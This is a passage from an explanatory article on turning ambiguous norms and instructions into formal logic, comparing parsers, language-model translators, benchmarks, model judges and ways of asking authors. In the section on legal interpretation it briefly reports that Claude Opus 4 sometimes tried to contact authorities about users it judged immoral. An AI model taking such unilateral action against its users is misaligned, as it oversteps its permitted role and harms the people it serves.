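| B within 10 s, then C within 15 s, then D within 5 s, avoiding A | 3 | 93% | 0.6% |
| B within 10 s, then C within 15 s or D within 5 s, avoiding A | 5 | 50% | 1.5%, over two readings |

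The last instruction has so many readings because "then" and "or" can also group in two ways. The robot may have to visit B before D, or D may be an alternative to the whole trip through B and C.

This is a good result for a small test in which the same researchers chose the instructions, the templates and the correct answers. They call it a set of case studies, not a large-scale benchmark. Their templates mainly cover reaching, avoiding, choosing and doing things in sequence, and the program needs explicit time limits, so it can't yet handle "Everyone will be treated fairly".

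The templates also exclude some readings of the instructions the software does handle. Suppose the robot reaches C after three seconds and drives through A after eight. This violates both formulas for the main example, because each requires the robot to stay out of A for the full ten seconds if it goes to C. Many people would say it avoided A while reaching C. Expressing that reading requires the "until" operator, U, as in ¬A U[0,10] C, but none of the 14 formulas contains it.

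### The reading that scored 1%

The instruction to reach B and then C while avoiding A shows why the list matters more than the ranking. Its two formulas are:

- **Avoid A after reaching B (99%):** F[0,10] (B ∧ F[0,15] C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A)
- **Avoid A throughout (1%):** F[0,10] (B ∧ F[0,15] C) ∧ G[0,25] ¬A

A system that kept only the top formula would discard the reading in which the robot avoids A from the start. If A is a chemical spill, the author probably intended that reading, and the robot could drive through the spill on its way to B without violating the formula the system kept.

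Fushimi and colleagues explain that the scores reflect the preferences of the parser, which has no information about what A contains, so the 99% isn't the probability that the author meant the later part of the trip. In their examples, the parser strongly favours attaching "while avoiding A" to a nearby phrase, and the whole-trip reading scores lower when the instruction describes a sequence. An engineer who dropped every reading below 5% would lose the whole-trip reading in three of the five cases.

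The limit of 40 trees could have a similar effect. It was high enough for these instructions, but a long legal sentence can have far more trees, and an unusual reading may rank below the fortieth.

### Asking ChatGPT for the list

In March 2026, Fushimi and colleagues gave the five ambiguous instructions to ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 Thinking. They used a new chat for each instruction, defined the regions and the permitted operators, and asked for a list of formulas without duplicates. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, of which 11 matched one of the 14 reference readings. It found every reading of three instructions, four of the five readings of another, and neither reading of the instruction to reach B and then C.

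Its mistakes concerned when the robot has to avoid A. For the trip from B to C, one of its formulas was

F[0,10] (B ∧ F[0,15] (C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A)).

Here G is inside the operator for reaching C, so the 15 seconds begin when the robot arrives at C. The robot can drive through A on the way from B to C and still satisfy the formula. This error is easy to miss because the formula differs from the correct one only in its brackets.

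ChatGPT missed only one reading of the five-reading instruction, the one that the grammar-based program scored lowest, at about 1 in 10,000. ChatGPT wrote a nearly identical formula in which the robot avoids A for 15 seconds instead of 25. The missed reading may be too unlikely to matter in practice. The mistakes about B and C are more serious because both missing readings are quite natural.

The comparison favours the grammar-based program because the correct answers were readings that its kind of grammar supports. The researchers also tried only one prompt and warn that another might have done better. OpenAI has since released newer models.

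Newer models are good at producing a single formula. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% of the sentences in three benchmarks for translation into LTL. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.5%, 73.3% and 96.2%.

These benchmarks have one correct formula for each sentence, so a model gets no credit for translating a different but legitimate reading or for detecting the ambiguity. Schön and colleagues wanted a translator that runs on a robot and never asks the user for clarification, because a robot in a mine may have to act at once and without a network connection. In their translator, a small model answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must avoid a place. The model gives each option a probability, but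 the translator keeps only the most probable option and discards any information about competing readings.

### Two formulas for every rover

Aruta and colleagues built a benchmark that does require several formulas for some sentences. It uses alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the source of the coalition operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in the rover formulas. The operator implicitly contains "there is" followed by "for every", because it means that there is a strategy for the agents in A that works in every course of events the others could bring about. A strategy here is a rule for choosing an agent's next action based on everything that has happened so far.

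Two experts wrote the 1,100 sentences and their formulas by hand, and three annotators reviewed them. Many of the sentences are hard to translate even though they have only one reading. For example, if the drone can guarantee that it will return to base "and the rover can too", the translator has to work out what the rover can do, but only one answer is correct. The sentences with a word like "every" are the ones with more than one reading, and a translation of such a sentence counts as correct only if it includes all the reference formulas.

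| System | 187 test sentences with one reading | 31 test sentences with several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-Coder-7B, after extra training | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1, with examples in the prompt | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, after extra training | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Qwen-3B, after extra training | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B, after extra training | 0.85 | 0.27 |

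GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 0.856. The systems are almost equal on sentences with one reading, so an engineer who looked only at those would miss how much they differ on the others. With only 31 sentences, each score in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.17. The top systems are too close to separate with that margin, but it is too small to explain the general drop.

The models' most common mistakes on these sentences were returning only one of the readings or combining both in one formula. They made these mistakes even though the prompt told them to write every reading on its own line and never merge two, named the two kinds of reading to look for, and included an example sentence with both. An engineer who simply asks for a translation gives the model much less guidance.

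The test also covers a narrower skill than the name "quantifier scope ambiguity" suggests. For the sentence about rovers and hazardous areas, the correct pair is the distributive and collective readings, although the appendix describes two quantifier orders. ATL has no ∀ or ∃, but with a fixed list of areas a model could still express these orders by joining one formula per area with ∨. It would get no credit for doing so. A model could also do well without working out any scopes, by learning that "every" calls for one formula about separate agents and another about a team. The 0.68 is therefore evidence about that pair of readings, not about whether models can list the readings of norms in general.

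### Who checks the formulas?

Schön and colleagues could use a program to test whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, because their models had to choose from given propositions. In Aruta and colleagues' benchmark, models name the propositions themselves. A model might write patient_discharged where the reference has discharged, and a program would treat these as unrelated. Aruta and colleagues therefore had six language models judge every translation that didn't match the reference exactly.

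To check the judges, two human experts labelled 599 translations and ended up agreeing with each other on all but one. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the judges disagreed, so the figures are lower than they would be for typical translations.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
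| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 was the best translator but one of the worst judges. It and GPT-5.2 often rejected a translation only because a proposition had a different name. When both rejected a translation that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama in 160 cases and disagreed with it in 26. GPT-5.4 gave its own translations a score of 0.634, compared with Llama's 0.856. With the strictest judges, the commercial models' scores on the 31 sentences with several readings fell to almost zero.

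The judges also had instructions to reject some correct formulas. They had to count rewriting p → q as ¬p ∨ q as a mistake, although the two are equivalent. Fushimi and colleagues' program is designed to merge different ways of writing the same reading, whereas this scoring can treat them as different answers.

The human labels aren't fully reliable either. In one translation about a help desk, the model swapped the two sides of every "until". The original sentence required a request to stay pending until someone supplied a missing detail. The swapped formula, detail_supplied U request_pending, is true whenever the request is pending and requires nothing afterwards. All six judges rejected the translation, which was correct by the definition of U, but the experts accepted it as faithful after discussion.

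### Several norms, one vocabulary

Inconsistent names are another problem when several people write the norms. One person may write "customer" and another "client", and a program that translates each sentence separately will treat them as different predicates. It then can't detect when two norms conflict or when their formulas have the same meaning.

In *NL2UNIFOL*, Magnini, Liga and Pasetto (2026) describe a system that gives a collection of sentences one shared vocabulary. They want to use it in a machine ethics project that collects norms from different stakeholders. A language model first translates each sentence into first-order logic. The system then represents each predicate by the things it applies to in the formulas, and compares predicates by this usage and by spelling. It groups predicates that are similar enough and replaces their names with the most frequent name in the group.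 It never merges predicates with different numbers of arguments, so "x is treated fairly" and "y treats x fairly" would remain separate.

The researchers tested the system on 748 sentences about nutrition. It reduced 1,170 predicates to 863, which took 307 replacements. The three researchers then judged each replacement and took a majority vote:

| Judgement | Replacements |
|---|---|
| Valid | 141 |
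| New name too general | 46 |
| Different meaning | 39 |
| Different kind of thing, such as a process and a state | 32 |
| New name too specific | 22 |
| Part of the meaning lost | 21 |
| Opposite meaning | 6 |

Only 45.9% of the replacements were valid by this vote, although the abstract describes the groupings as correct in the majority of cases. Some of the others may be harmless, since calling a lean protein a protein doesn't always matter. The six reversals are the most worrying for norms. Predicates with opposite meanings often apply to the same things, so comparing usage probably doesn't separate them well. Replacing "withholds the data" with "releases the data" would turn a prohibition on withholding the data into a prohibition on releasing it.

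A wrong replacement affects every formula that contains the predicate, so listing several readings of a norm doesn't protect against it. A wrong replacement can also remove readings from the list. If the system replaces both "fair" and "lawful" with one name, two readings that differ only in those words become identical, and the merging stage will delete one.

NL2UNIFOL produces one formula per sentence, in a logic without operators for time or obligation. Magnini and colleagues plan to extend it to logics that suit norms better. For now, the experiment is mostly evidence that a person needs to check a shared vocabulary.

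### Competing translations in a commercial product

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which companies use to test a chatbot's answers against a written policy, such as a staff handbook. The service looks for competing translations, but not of the norm itself. AWS's documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes two separate translations.

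The company first uploads its handbook, and the software extracts a set of rules. One of the documentation's examples is, in the notation used here,

(isFullTime ∧ tenureMonths > 12) → eligibleForParentalLeave.

The software also produces a fidelity report, which scores how much of the handbook the rules cover and how accurately, and links each rule to the statements that support it. The documentation doesn't describe any list of alternative readings at this stage. A reviewer can trace a rule to its sentence, but a rule based on the wrong reading would link to the same sentence as a correct one. AWS advises companies to supply clear, unambiguous rules, and to edit the resulting rule if the software has misinterpreted the handbook.

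The service compares translations later, when an employee asks the chatbot a question. Several language models independently translate the question and the chatbot's answer into values for the variables. The confidence score is the percentage of models whose translations are equivalent. If a translation's score falls below a threshold set by the company, the service reports an ambiguity and returns up to two interpretations, with up to two scenarios that show how they differ.

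This measures disagreement between models, which isn't the same as ambiguity. A sentence with two readings can still score 1.0 if all the models default to the same one. In the 2023 experiment on "every cow saw a dog", a panel of the tested models would probably have agreed on surface scope most of the time. The limit of two interpretations would also be too low for sentences like the robot instruction, which has five readings.

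The rule language excludes some readings before any model processes the sentence. Its documented operators are "if … then", "and", "or", "not", equality and numerical comparison, with no quantifiers or temporal operators. Each rule applies to whichever employee the conversation concerns, so it acts as a ∀ with the widest scope. "All employees will not have access to payroll data" therefore becomes ¬hasPayrollAccess, meaning that no employee has access. To express "not all", someone would have to add a separate variable about the whole staff.

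In June 2026, Amazon added a feature that can automatically rewrite the descriptions of variables so that ambiguous translations occur less often, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). This is convenient when the models fail to convert two years into 24 months, but the wording of a description can also settle a question of policy.

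Suppose someone worked part-time for a year and has worked full-time for the past six months. This employee qualifies for parental leave only if part-time work counts toward the required 12 months. The documentation's example of a good description defines tenureMonths as the number of complete months the person has been "continuously employed", which counts all 18. With that description the models are more likely to agree, and the service will approve the leave. If the handbook's author meant 12 months of full-time work, the approval is still a mistake, and the new description has removed the warning about it.

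## How can the intended reading be picked from the list?

The norm's author is the best person to choose from the list, but most authors can't read formulas. A program therefore has to present the choice in a form they can understand, such as a question in English or an example to judge. If the author has left the company or never replies, the engineer needs another way to choose.

### Correcting the translation phrase by phrase

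In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate a sentence into LTL and list which phrases matched which parts of the formula. The user could edit, add or delete entries, and the model then translated the sentence again using the corrected list.

One of their sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." Its author meant G (a → (b ∨ X b)), so b has to hold immediately or one step later. The tool produced G (a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Changing the translation of the second half of the sentence to b ∨ X b was enough to correct the whole formula.

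Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be difficult, at least nine of which were ambiguous. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, translated 16 correctly on the first attempt and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. The researchers made the corrections and could compare the translations with the experts' formulas, so the result shows that a wrong translation is quick to repair once someone notices it, but not that the people writing the sentences would notice it.

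The method is poorly suited to resolving scope. The two readings of "Every agent can prevent a breach" have the same pieces, so every row of the list can be right while the pieces are in the wrong order. A user could add the whole sentence as one phrase with its own translation, but that amounts to writing the formula by hand. The list works better for the meaning of "will", because the user only has to change an F to a G in one row.

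### Asking the author questions

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, describe a system that asks questions before it translates a requirement into STL. It first asks for missing information, such as a time limit or a threshold. It then deals with ambiguity in five steps:

1. A small model trained for this purpose decides whether the requirement is ambiguous.
2. GPT-4o translates the requirement several times, with enough randomness for the formulas to differ.
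3. GPT-4o translates each formula back into English.
4. It compares the English versions with one another and with the original, and writes a question about the point where they differ.
5. It adds the user's answer to the requirement, and the process repeats until the small model finds no ambiguity.

Human judges found that 94.6% of the questions identified the real ambiguity when the formulas were translated back into English, versus 67.1% when GPT-4o compared the formulas directly.

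In the paper's main example, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ has to decrease "for the next 30 seconds". The system asks by how much, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user answers that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5).

The system asked a good question and got a clear answer, but it mistranslated that answer into this formula. G is outside the scope of F, so its 30 seconds start at the beginning of the trace. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula restricts x₂ during seconds 0 to 30. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5, rather than to decrease by 0.5.

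Such errors didn't dominate the evaluation. Ten people with at least three years' experience of STL answered the system's questions about requirements from two existing datasets. Where the ambiguity concerned timing or logical structure, 92.8% of the final formulas were correct on one dataset and 93.4% on the other. General-purpose models that followed the same two stages without the specialised parts reached at most 74.3% and 61.4%.

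Much of the advantage comes from detecting the ambiguity. On a purpose-built test set, the trained detector classified 93.1% of requirements correctly, against 54.9% for GPT-4o and 72.0% for three computer science students with brief training. GPT-4o had written the ambiguous examples by altering clear requirements, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing. However, it did almost as well on requirements from the original datasets. The general-purpose models tested are all old now, and current ones may detect more ambiguities.

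The people who answered the questions had not written the requirements. When Fang and colleagues compared the formulas produced by different people's answers to the same requirement, 87.2% of the pairs matched. They take this as a sign of consistency, but about one pair in eight differed, even among specialists, so an engineer who answers on the author's behalf may not give the answer the author would.

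Asking questions also takes time. The full system needed an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement, so a company with 200 norms could expect about 740 rounds. Like Amazon's confidence score, the comparison can't reveal an ambiguity if every translation uses the same default reading.

### Showing the author a record

A question in English can itself be ambiguous. The program can avoid this by showing the author a record that satisfies one reading and violates another, called a distinguishing trace, and asking whether the bank kept the norm.

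Suppose three readings of "Everyone will be treated fairly" remain: G ∀x T(x) (everyone every day), F ∀x T(x) (everyone on the same day) and ∀x F T(x) (each person on some day). Two records are enough to choose among them.

| Record | Customer | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ana | fair | not fair | fair |
| First | Ben | not fair | fair | not fair |
| Second | Ana | not fair | fair | not fair |
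| Second | Ben | not fair | fair | not fair |

In the first record, the bank treats each customer fairly on some day but never both on the same day. If the author accepts this record, the intended reading is ∀x F T(x), because the other two readings require at least one day on which the bank treats both fairly. If the author rejects it, the program shows the second record, in which the bank treats both fairly on day 2. The intended reading is then F ∀x T(x) if the author accepts the second record and G ∀x T(x) if not.

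Two questions are enough because the readings form a chain in which each entails the next. Any record therefore violates the readings on the stricter side of a single point in the chain and satisfies the rest. For a longer chain, the program can start in the middle and halve the list with each answer, so eight readings take three questions.

Most people who write a fairness norm would presumably reject both records, so records that test whom "everyone" covers are more useful. The program could show one record in which the bank mistreats Cara, who joined on day 2, and another in which it sells the data of Ana, who has closed her account. An author who objects only to the first means current customers, one who objects only to the second means customers at the start, and one who objects to both probably means anyone who has ever been a customer.

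*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses the same idea without starting from a list of readings. Its program generates every LTL formula up to a certain size that fits the answers so far. It takes one as its current guess, picks a rival and looks for a finite trace that satisfies only one of them. It then asks the norm's author about that trace and discards every formula that conflicts with the answer, which always includes either the guess or the rival. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing and the program drops the rival without asking.

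This procedure provably ends with a formula equivalent to the intended one, provided that the intended formula is within the size limit, the program compares all the candidates, and every answer is correct. In the worst case, each question eliminates only one meaning. In tests with 36 target formulas and up to 5.1 million candidates, the program found every target. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 when it considered only what could happen in a particular simulated environment. Likewise, if the bank's accounts never close, nobody has to answer questions about former customers.

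The program can also use hints in ordinary language. In one example, a robot must deliver each object it picks up before picking up another. The program needed 20 answers without a hint and 16 with the hint that a delivery should follow a pickup. This hint is true but incomplete, because it doesn't forbid a second pickup before the delivery. A wrong hint can lead to the wrong formula if the program uses hints to narrow the search. If it uses them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, a wrong hint wastes some questions but can't exclude the intended formula.

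A list from a grammar needs fewer questions, but it may omit the intended reading. Roy and Huang make this criticism of an earlier method by Gavran and colleagues, which also asked users to judge distinguishing behaviours but started from a restricted set of candidates. Roy and Huang's own search instead needs a limit on formula size. In their experiments, they set this limit one step above the size of the target formula, which a real user wouldn't know. The search also covers only formulas without quantifiers, so the bank would have to list its customers by name.

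### What the method assumes about the answers

In the experiments, a program that already had the target formula gave all the answers, so they were never wrong. A real author may misread a record, and one wrong answer permanently removes the intended formula.

The author also has to judge whether the bank complied, not whether the result is good. In the first record, Ana has two fair days and Ben has one. An author who means ∀x F T(x) might still answer no out of sympathy for Ben, and the program would then discard the intended reading.

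Another problem is that the marks in the table depend on having already decided what counts as fair. If the records showed actual decisions, such as "refused Ben a loan", an author who said no might be objecting to the refusal itself or to its timing. It is therefore safer to define T(x) first and use the records only to settle scope and time.

The method also doesn't always reveal that the intended reading is missing from the list. Suppose the author means "from some day on", which isn't among the three readings. On a closed record, this reading requires the bank to treat everyone fairly on the last day. The author rejects the first record because Ben's last day is unfair, and the second because nobody's last day is fair. The program then selects the "every day" reading. If the common fair day in the second record had been day 3, the author would have accepted that record, and the program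 would have selected the "one common day" reading. Both selections are wrong, but the author's answers are consistent with the selected reading each time, so they don't expose the error.

Adding "from some day on" to the list fixes this case, but a closed record can't distinguish that reading from "again and again". To distinguish them, the program has to describe an endless record to the author, for example one in which days 1 and 2 repeat forever.

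### Borrowing from the law

Judges often have to interpret a statute without being able to ask the legislators what they meant. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues test two legal remedies for ambiguity on the principles that govern AI models. Interpretive constraints leave a rule unchanged but specify how everyone who applies it should read it. Rule refinement rewrites the rule, as an agency does when it turns a broad statute into detailed regulations.

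They took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and reworded them as commands. Five open-weight models then judged whether chatbot responses from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One rule requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality, recognition, fair treatment" and protection from discrimination. The models disagreed about this rule in 94% of conversations.

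Many of these conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality. A soup recipe may or may not comply, depending on whether the rule applies to every response or only when equality comes up. The rule omits the condition for when it applies, as the bank's norm did before an engineer added D(x).

Differences in interpretation can affect what a model does. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities about users whose behaviour it considered seriously immoral. Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that this may be because the constitution asks for responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run", and reporting a user could be one way to comply.

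He and colleagues measure disagreement among the five judges with entropy. If a share p of the judges finds that a response complies, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

To test interpretive constraints, the researchers gave all five models the same reading strategy and compared the results with those of models given none. They used twelve strategies, most based on canons, the traditional principles judges use to interpret statutes. The table shows average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five rules with the most disagreement. Where strategies tied, it lists only one.

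| Rule, in short | No strategy | Most agreement | Least agreement with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55, treat a list as complete | 0.79, keep to the plain words |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40, follow the rule's purpose | 0.55, treat a list as complete |
| Be cautious | 0.56 | 0.42, make the parts compatible | 0.57, give a repeated word one meaning |
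| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57, give every word a function | 0.71, read general words broadly |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43, treat a list as complete | 0.67, don't extend the rule to cases it omits |

Nearly every strategy reduced disagreement, but none was best for every rule. Treating a list as complete worked best for two rules and worst for another. Even the best strategy left a lot of disagreement about the fair treatment rule. In a separate test, a single model gave almost the same verdicts on that rule whichever strategy it followed. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from differences between the models, which instructions on how to read a rule only partly remove.

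For rule refinement, one model simulated twelve readers by applying each strategy in turn, and a smaller model rewrote the five rules on which those readers disagreed most. The researchers tried both prompting the smaller model with difficult conversations and using reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement and closeness to the original wording. The rewrites they selected reduced average entropy on new conversations from 0.34 to 0.04.

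Seven people then checked whether the rewrites had changed the rules' meaning. A majority found the meaning preserved in every rewrite from the version of reinforcement learning that trained on all five rules together, but for only one rule in five with prompting. One prompted rewrite turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme.

Three of the five selected rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition. For example, a response that had to "discourage and oppose" torture now only has to avoid promoting or condoning it. The other two replace "minimize" with "prioritize actions that reduce". The rewrites mostly settle whether a response has to do something or only refrain from something. None of them settles the order of quantifiers or a deadline. Some of the agreement probably comes from the new rules requiring less, since even a recipe satisfies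 the one about torture.

He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee agreement with the rule's author. The canons can still help with scope when nobody can ask the author. One canon favours a reading that furthers a document's purpose over one that obstructs it, which supports the "none" reading of "All users' data will not be shared".

### Encoding the strongest reading

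An engineer who can't find out what the author meant could encode the strongest reading, the one that entails all the others. A system that satisfies it also satisfies the intended reading, whichever that is. Among the ten readings of the bank's norm in the earlier table, ∀x G T(x) entails the other nine. Encoding the strongest reading would also have kept the robot out of A for its whole trip to B and C, regardless of the parser's scores.

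The engineer has to compare readings of the whole norm, because a stronger reading of one phrase can make the norm weaker. In "The operator will shut the system down if every monitor reports a fault," the condition can mean that all the monitors report the same fault or that each reports some fault. The same-fault reading is the stronger condition, so it requires a shutdown in fewer cases. If one of two monitors reports overheating and the other a data leak, the operator has to act only under the second reading.

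Sometimes no reading is the strongest. The reading about customers at the start and the reading about current customers don't entail each other, but an engineer can require both by joining them with ∧. Other readings contradict each other. For example, "Three agents will spend $100 a day on testing" can mean $100 each or $100 altogether. If both amounts are exact, no budget satisfies both readings.

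A strongest reading may also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the bank has enough money to treat only one of its two customers fairly each day. It then cannot satisfy G ∀x T(x) or F ∀x T(x). A planning program would find no plan, and a monitor would report a violation whatever the bank did. A realizability check like the one in NASA's FRET could reveal the problem in advance.

The engineer could then fall back on the strongest reading that the bank can satisfy. Here that is ∀x G F T(x), under which Ana and Ben take turns forever. But the bank decides how much money to set aside, so this policy would let it weaken the norm by cutting the budget, even though a regulator might well have wanted it to spend more.

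Choosing a strongest reading that a system can satisfy may still do harm, as in the hospital whose staff would all lose access to patient records. This policy works best for prohibitions where a violation is hard to undo and extra caution has few drawbacks, such as a ban on driving through a chemical spill. It is much riskier for a norm that also determines who gets access to something they need.

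### Keeping several readings

An engineer can also keep all the readings and give each a probability. The system then needs a rule for choosing a plan, because one plan may satisfy some of the formulas and violate others. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) sets out four such rules, including maximum coverage and minimum regret. Maximum coverage favours the plan that satisfies the most formulas, which suits specifications from several experts. Minimum regret also weights each formula by its probability, which suits specifications inferred from demonstrations.

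Suppose the bank's budget allows only two plans. Under plan 1, it treats both customers fairly on day 1 and neither fairly after that. Under plan 2, it treats one customer fairly each day, alternating between the two forever. The probabilities are invented.

| Reading | Probability | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common day | 50% | satisfied | violated |
| Separate days, again and again | 15% | violated | satisfied |
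| Each on some day | 35% | satisfied | satisfied |
| Formulas satisfied | | 2 | 2 |
| Total probability satisfied | | 85% | 50% |

Maximum coverage gives a tie. It is also affected by how the software made the list, because a reading that appears twice under different formulas counts twice. Minimum regret chooses plan 1, although almost anyone would think plan 2 fairer. The criterion depends only on whether each formula is satisfied, not on how badly the bank treats people when it violates one. An engineer could weight violations by harm, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

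Keeping unlikely readings still has an advantage over choosing the most probable one. With the parser's scores for the trip from B to C, a robot that avoids A throughout satisfies readings whose scores total 100%, while a robot that drives through A on its way to B satisfies 99%. Under minimum regret, the robot therefore takes a detour if there is one. But if the only route to B goes through A, staying out satisfies neither formula, so the robot drives through the spill, and the parser's scores are a poor reason to take that risk.

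At that point the robot could stop and ask the author which reading was intended. It can compare what each reading requires next and ask only when the readings conflict, so nobody has to answer questions about situations that never arise. Until the answer comes, the robot can follow the strictest reading if waiting is safe. A robot in a mine with no network connection may not be able to ask.

Probabilities also make mistaken answers less damaging. Suppose the three readings of the bank's norm start out equally likely and the author judges nine records out of ten correctly. If the author accepts the first record, the probability of ∀x F T(x) rises from 33% to 82%, but the other two readings keep 9% each, so later answers can still correct a mistake. If the author accepts another record of the same kind, and any mistakes are independent, the probability of ∀x F T(x) rises to 98%.

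A regulator deciding whether to fine the bank can't do much with a verdict that it is 15% likely to be in breach. The monitor can record a separate verdict for each reading, but somebody still has to choose a reading before a fine is imposed.

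## Can a procedure guarantee that the formula says what the author meant?

A model checker can prove that a system satisfies a formula, but not that the formula has the meaning the norm's author intended.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a system with a formula, from validation, which compares the formula with what somebody wanted. Amster and Baker note in *claimcheck* (2026) that successful verification is no evidence of successful validation.

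*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why validation is harder to automate. Dai, Liu and colleagues treat a formula's meaning as the set of behaviours it allows, and the author's meaning as the set the author intends. The formula is correct if the two sets are the same. A program can often compare the sets for two formulas, but it can't compare a formula with an intention, because only the author knows which behaviours are intended. *Language and communication problems in formalization* (Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini) quotes the computer scientist Egon Börger to the same effect: "there are no mathematical means to prove the correctness" of the step from an informal description to a precise one.

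Expert review doesn't guarantee that a formula matches what its author meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists and forbids repetitions. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty result would pass verification. Researchers later caught the error automatically by testing the specification on deliberately wrong outputs. This worked because they had examples of correct outputs to start from, but the author of a new norm usually hasn't written such examples down.

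Benchmarks have the same problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified programs in the language Lean, found 21 reference specifications based on a misreading of the problem description. A model's correct translations of those descriptions would not have matched the reference specifications.

### Checks that pass on the wrong reading

Fantechi and colleagues discuss a well-known exercise in specifying the controls of a steam boiler. One sentence mentions lines "connecting each physical unit with the control unit". They give it two readings, which come to the following if x and z stand for physical units, such as pumps, and y for control units:

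- **Separate control units:** ∀x ∃y (Connected(x, y) ∧ ∀z (Connected(z, y) → z = x))
- **One common control unit:** ∃y ∀x Connected(x, y)

Suppose the author wants separate control units, so that one failure can't disable every pump, but the engineer writes the common-unit formula. The boiler's designers then connect all the pumps to a single control unit.

| Check | What it tests | Result for the wrong formula |
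|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Can the formula be true at all? | Pass, because one shared unit makes it true |
| Consistency | Can it be true together with the other requirements? | Pass, unless another requirement rules out sharing |
| Equivalence | Do two independent translations have the same meaning? | Pass, if both translators took the same reading |
| Verification | Does the design satisfy the formula? | Pass, because the design has one shared unit |

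The boiler passes every check and still has the weakness that the author wanted to exclude.

Agreement between translations looks like the most promising of these checks, but translators can share a mistake. Dai and colleagues asked the model Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications of a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is no such place. Eight specifications made the same error, allowing −1 even when such a place exists, and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

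Their remedy is to build two artificial languages for each task, with different building blocks, and have the model write the specification separately in each. The method accepts a specification only if a program proves the two versions equivalent. The idea is that a mistake in one language is less likely to recur in the other. Compared with the best alternative they tested, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on another. It may help less with ambiguity, because a model that always reads "each … a" as "one common" can express that reading in both languages. In one case study, though, disagreement between the two versions revealed an ambiguity in the task.

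Amster and Baker's tool translates the formula back into English using a model that hasn't seen the original requirement, so the model can't repeat its wording. A second model then judges whether the two texts give the same guarantee. The usual doubts about model judges apply, and the method also has the same weakness as ContrAgent's back-translations, because "Each pump is connected to a control unit" would match either of the boiler formulas.

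### Can people check a formula?

If programs can't validate a formula, the author could try reading it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how well people understand LTL after a roboticist introducing it at a research talk made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In three of their surveys in *Little Tricky Logic*, people translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

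| Participants | Wrong translations into English | Wrong translations into LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students on a later course | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G, which turns a rule for every moment into a rule for a single moment. When reading formulas, many people forgot that U requires its second condition to come true eventually. They did better when they only had to decide whether one given trace satisfied a formula. In the larger group of students, 64 of 513 such answers (about 12%) showed a misconception.

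The sentences described a panel of coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive, and the researchers had decided in advance what they meant. The study therefore measured knowledge of LTL, not whether people can recognise their own intention in a formula. Some sentences were still ambiguous, and the researchers' list of errors includes 18 answers from the larger group of students that were correct for a different, reasonable reading of the English. For example, some students took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light is off now.

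Validating a formula requires working out everything it allows, which is also harder than reading it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a simple game of capture the flag and a set of STL constraints on one team's moves. The participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the constraints would win, some such plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy them.

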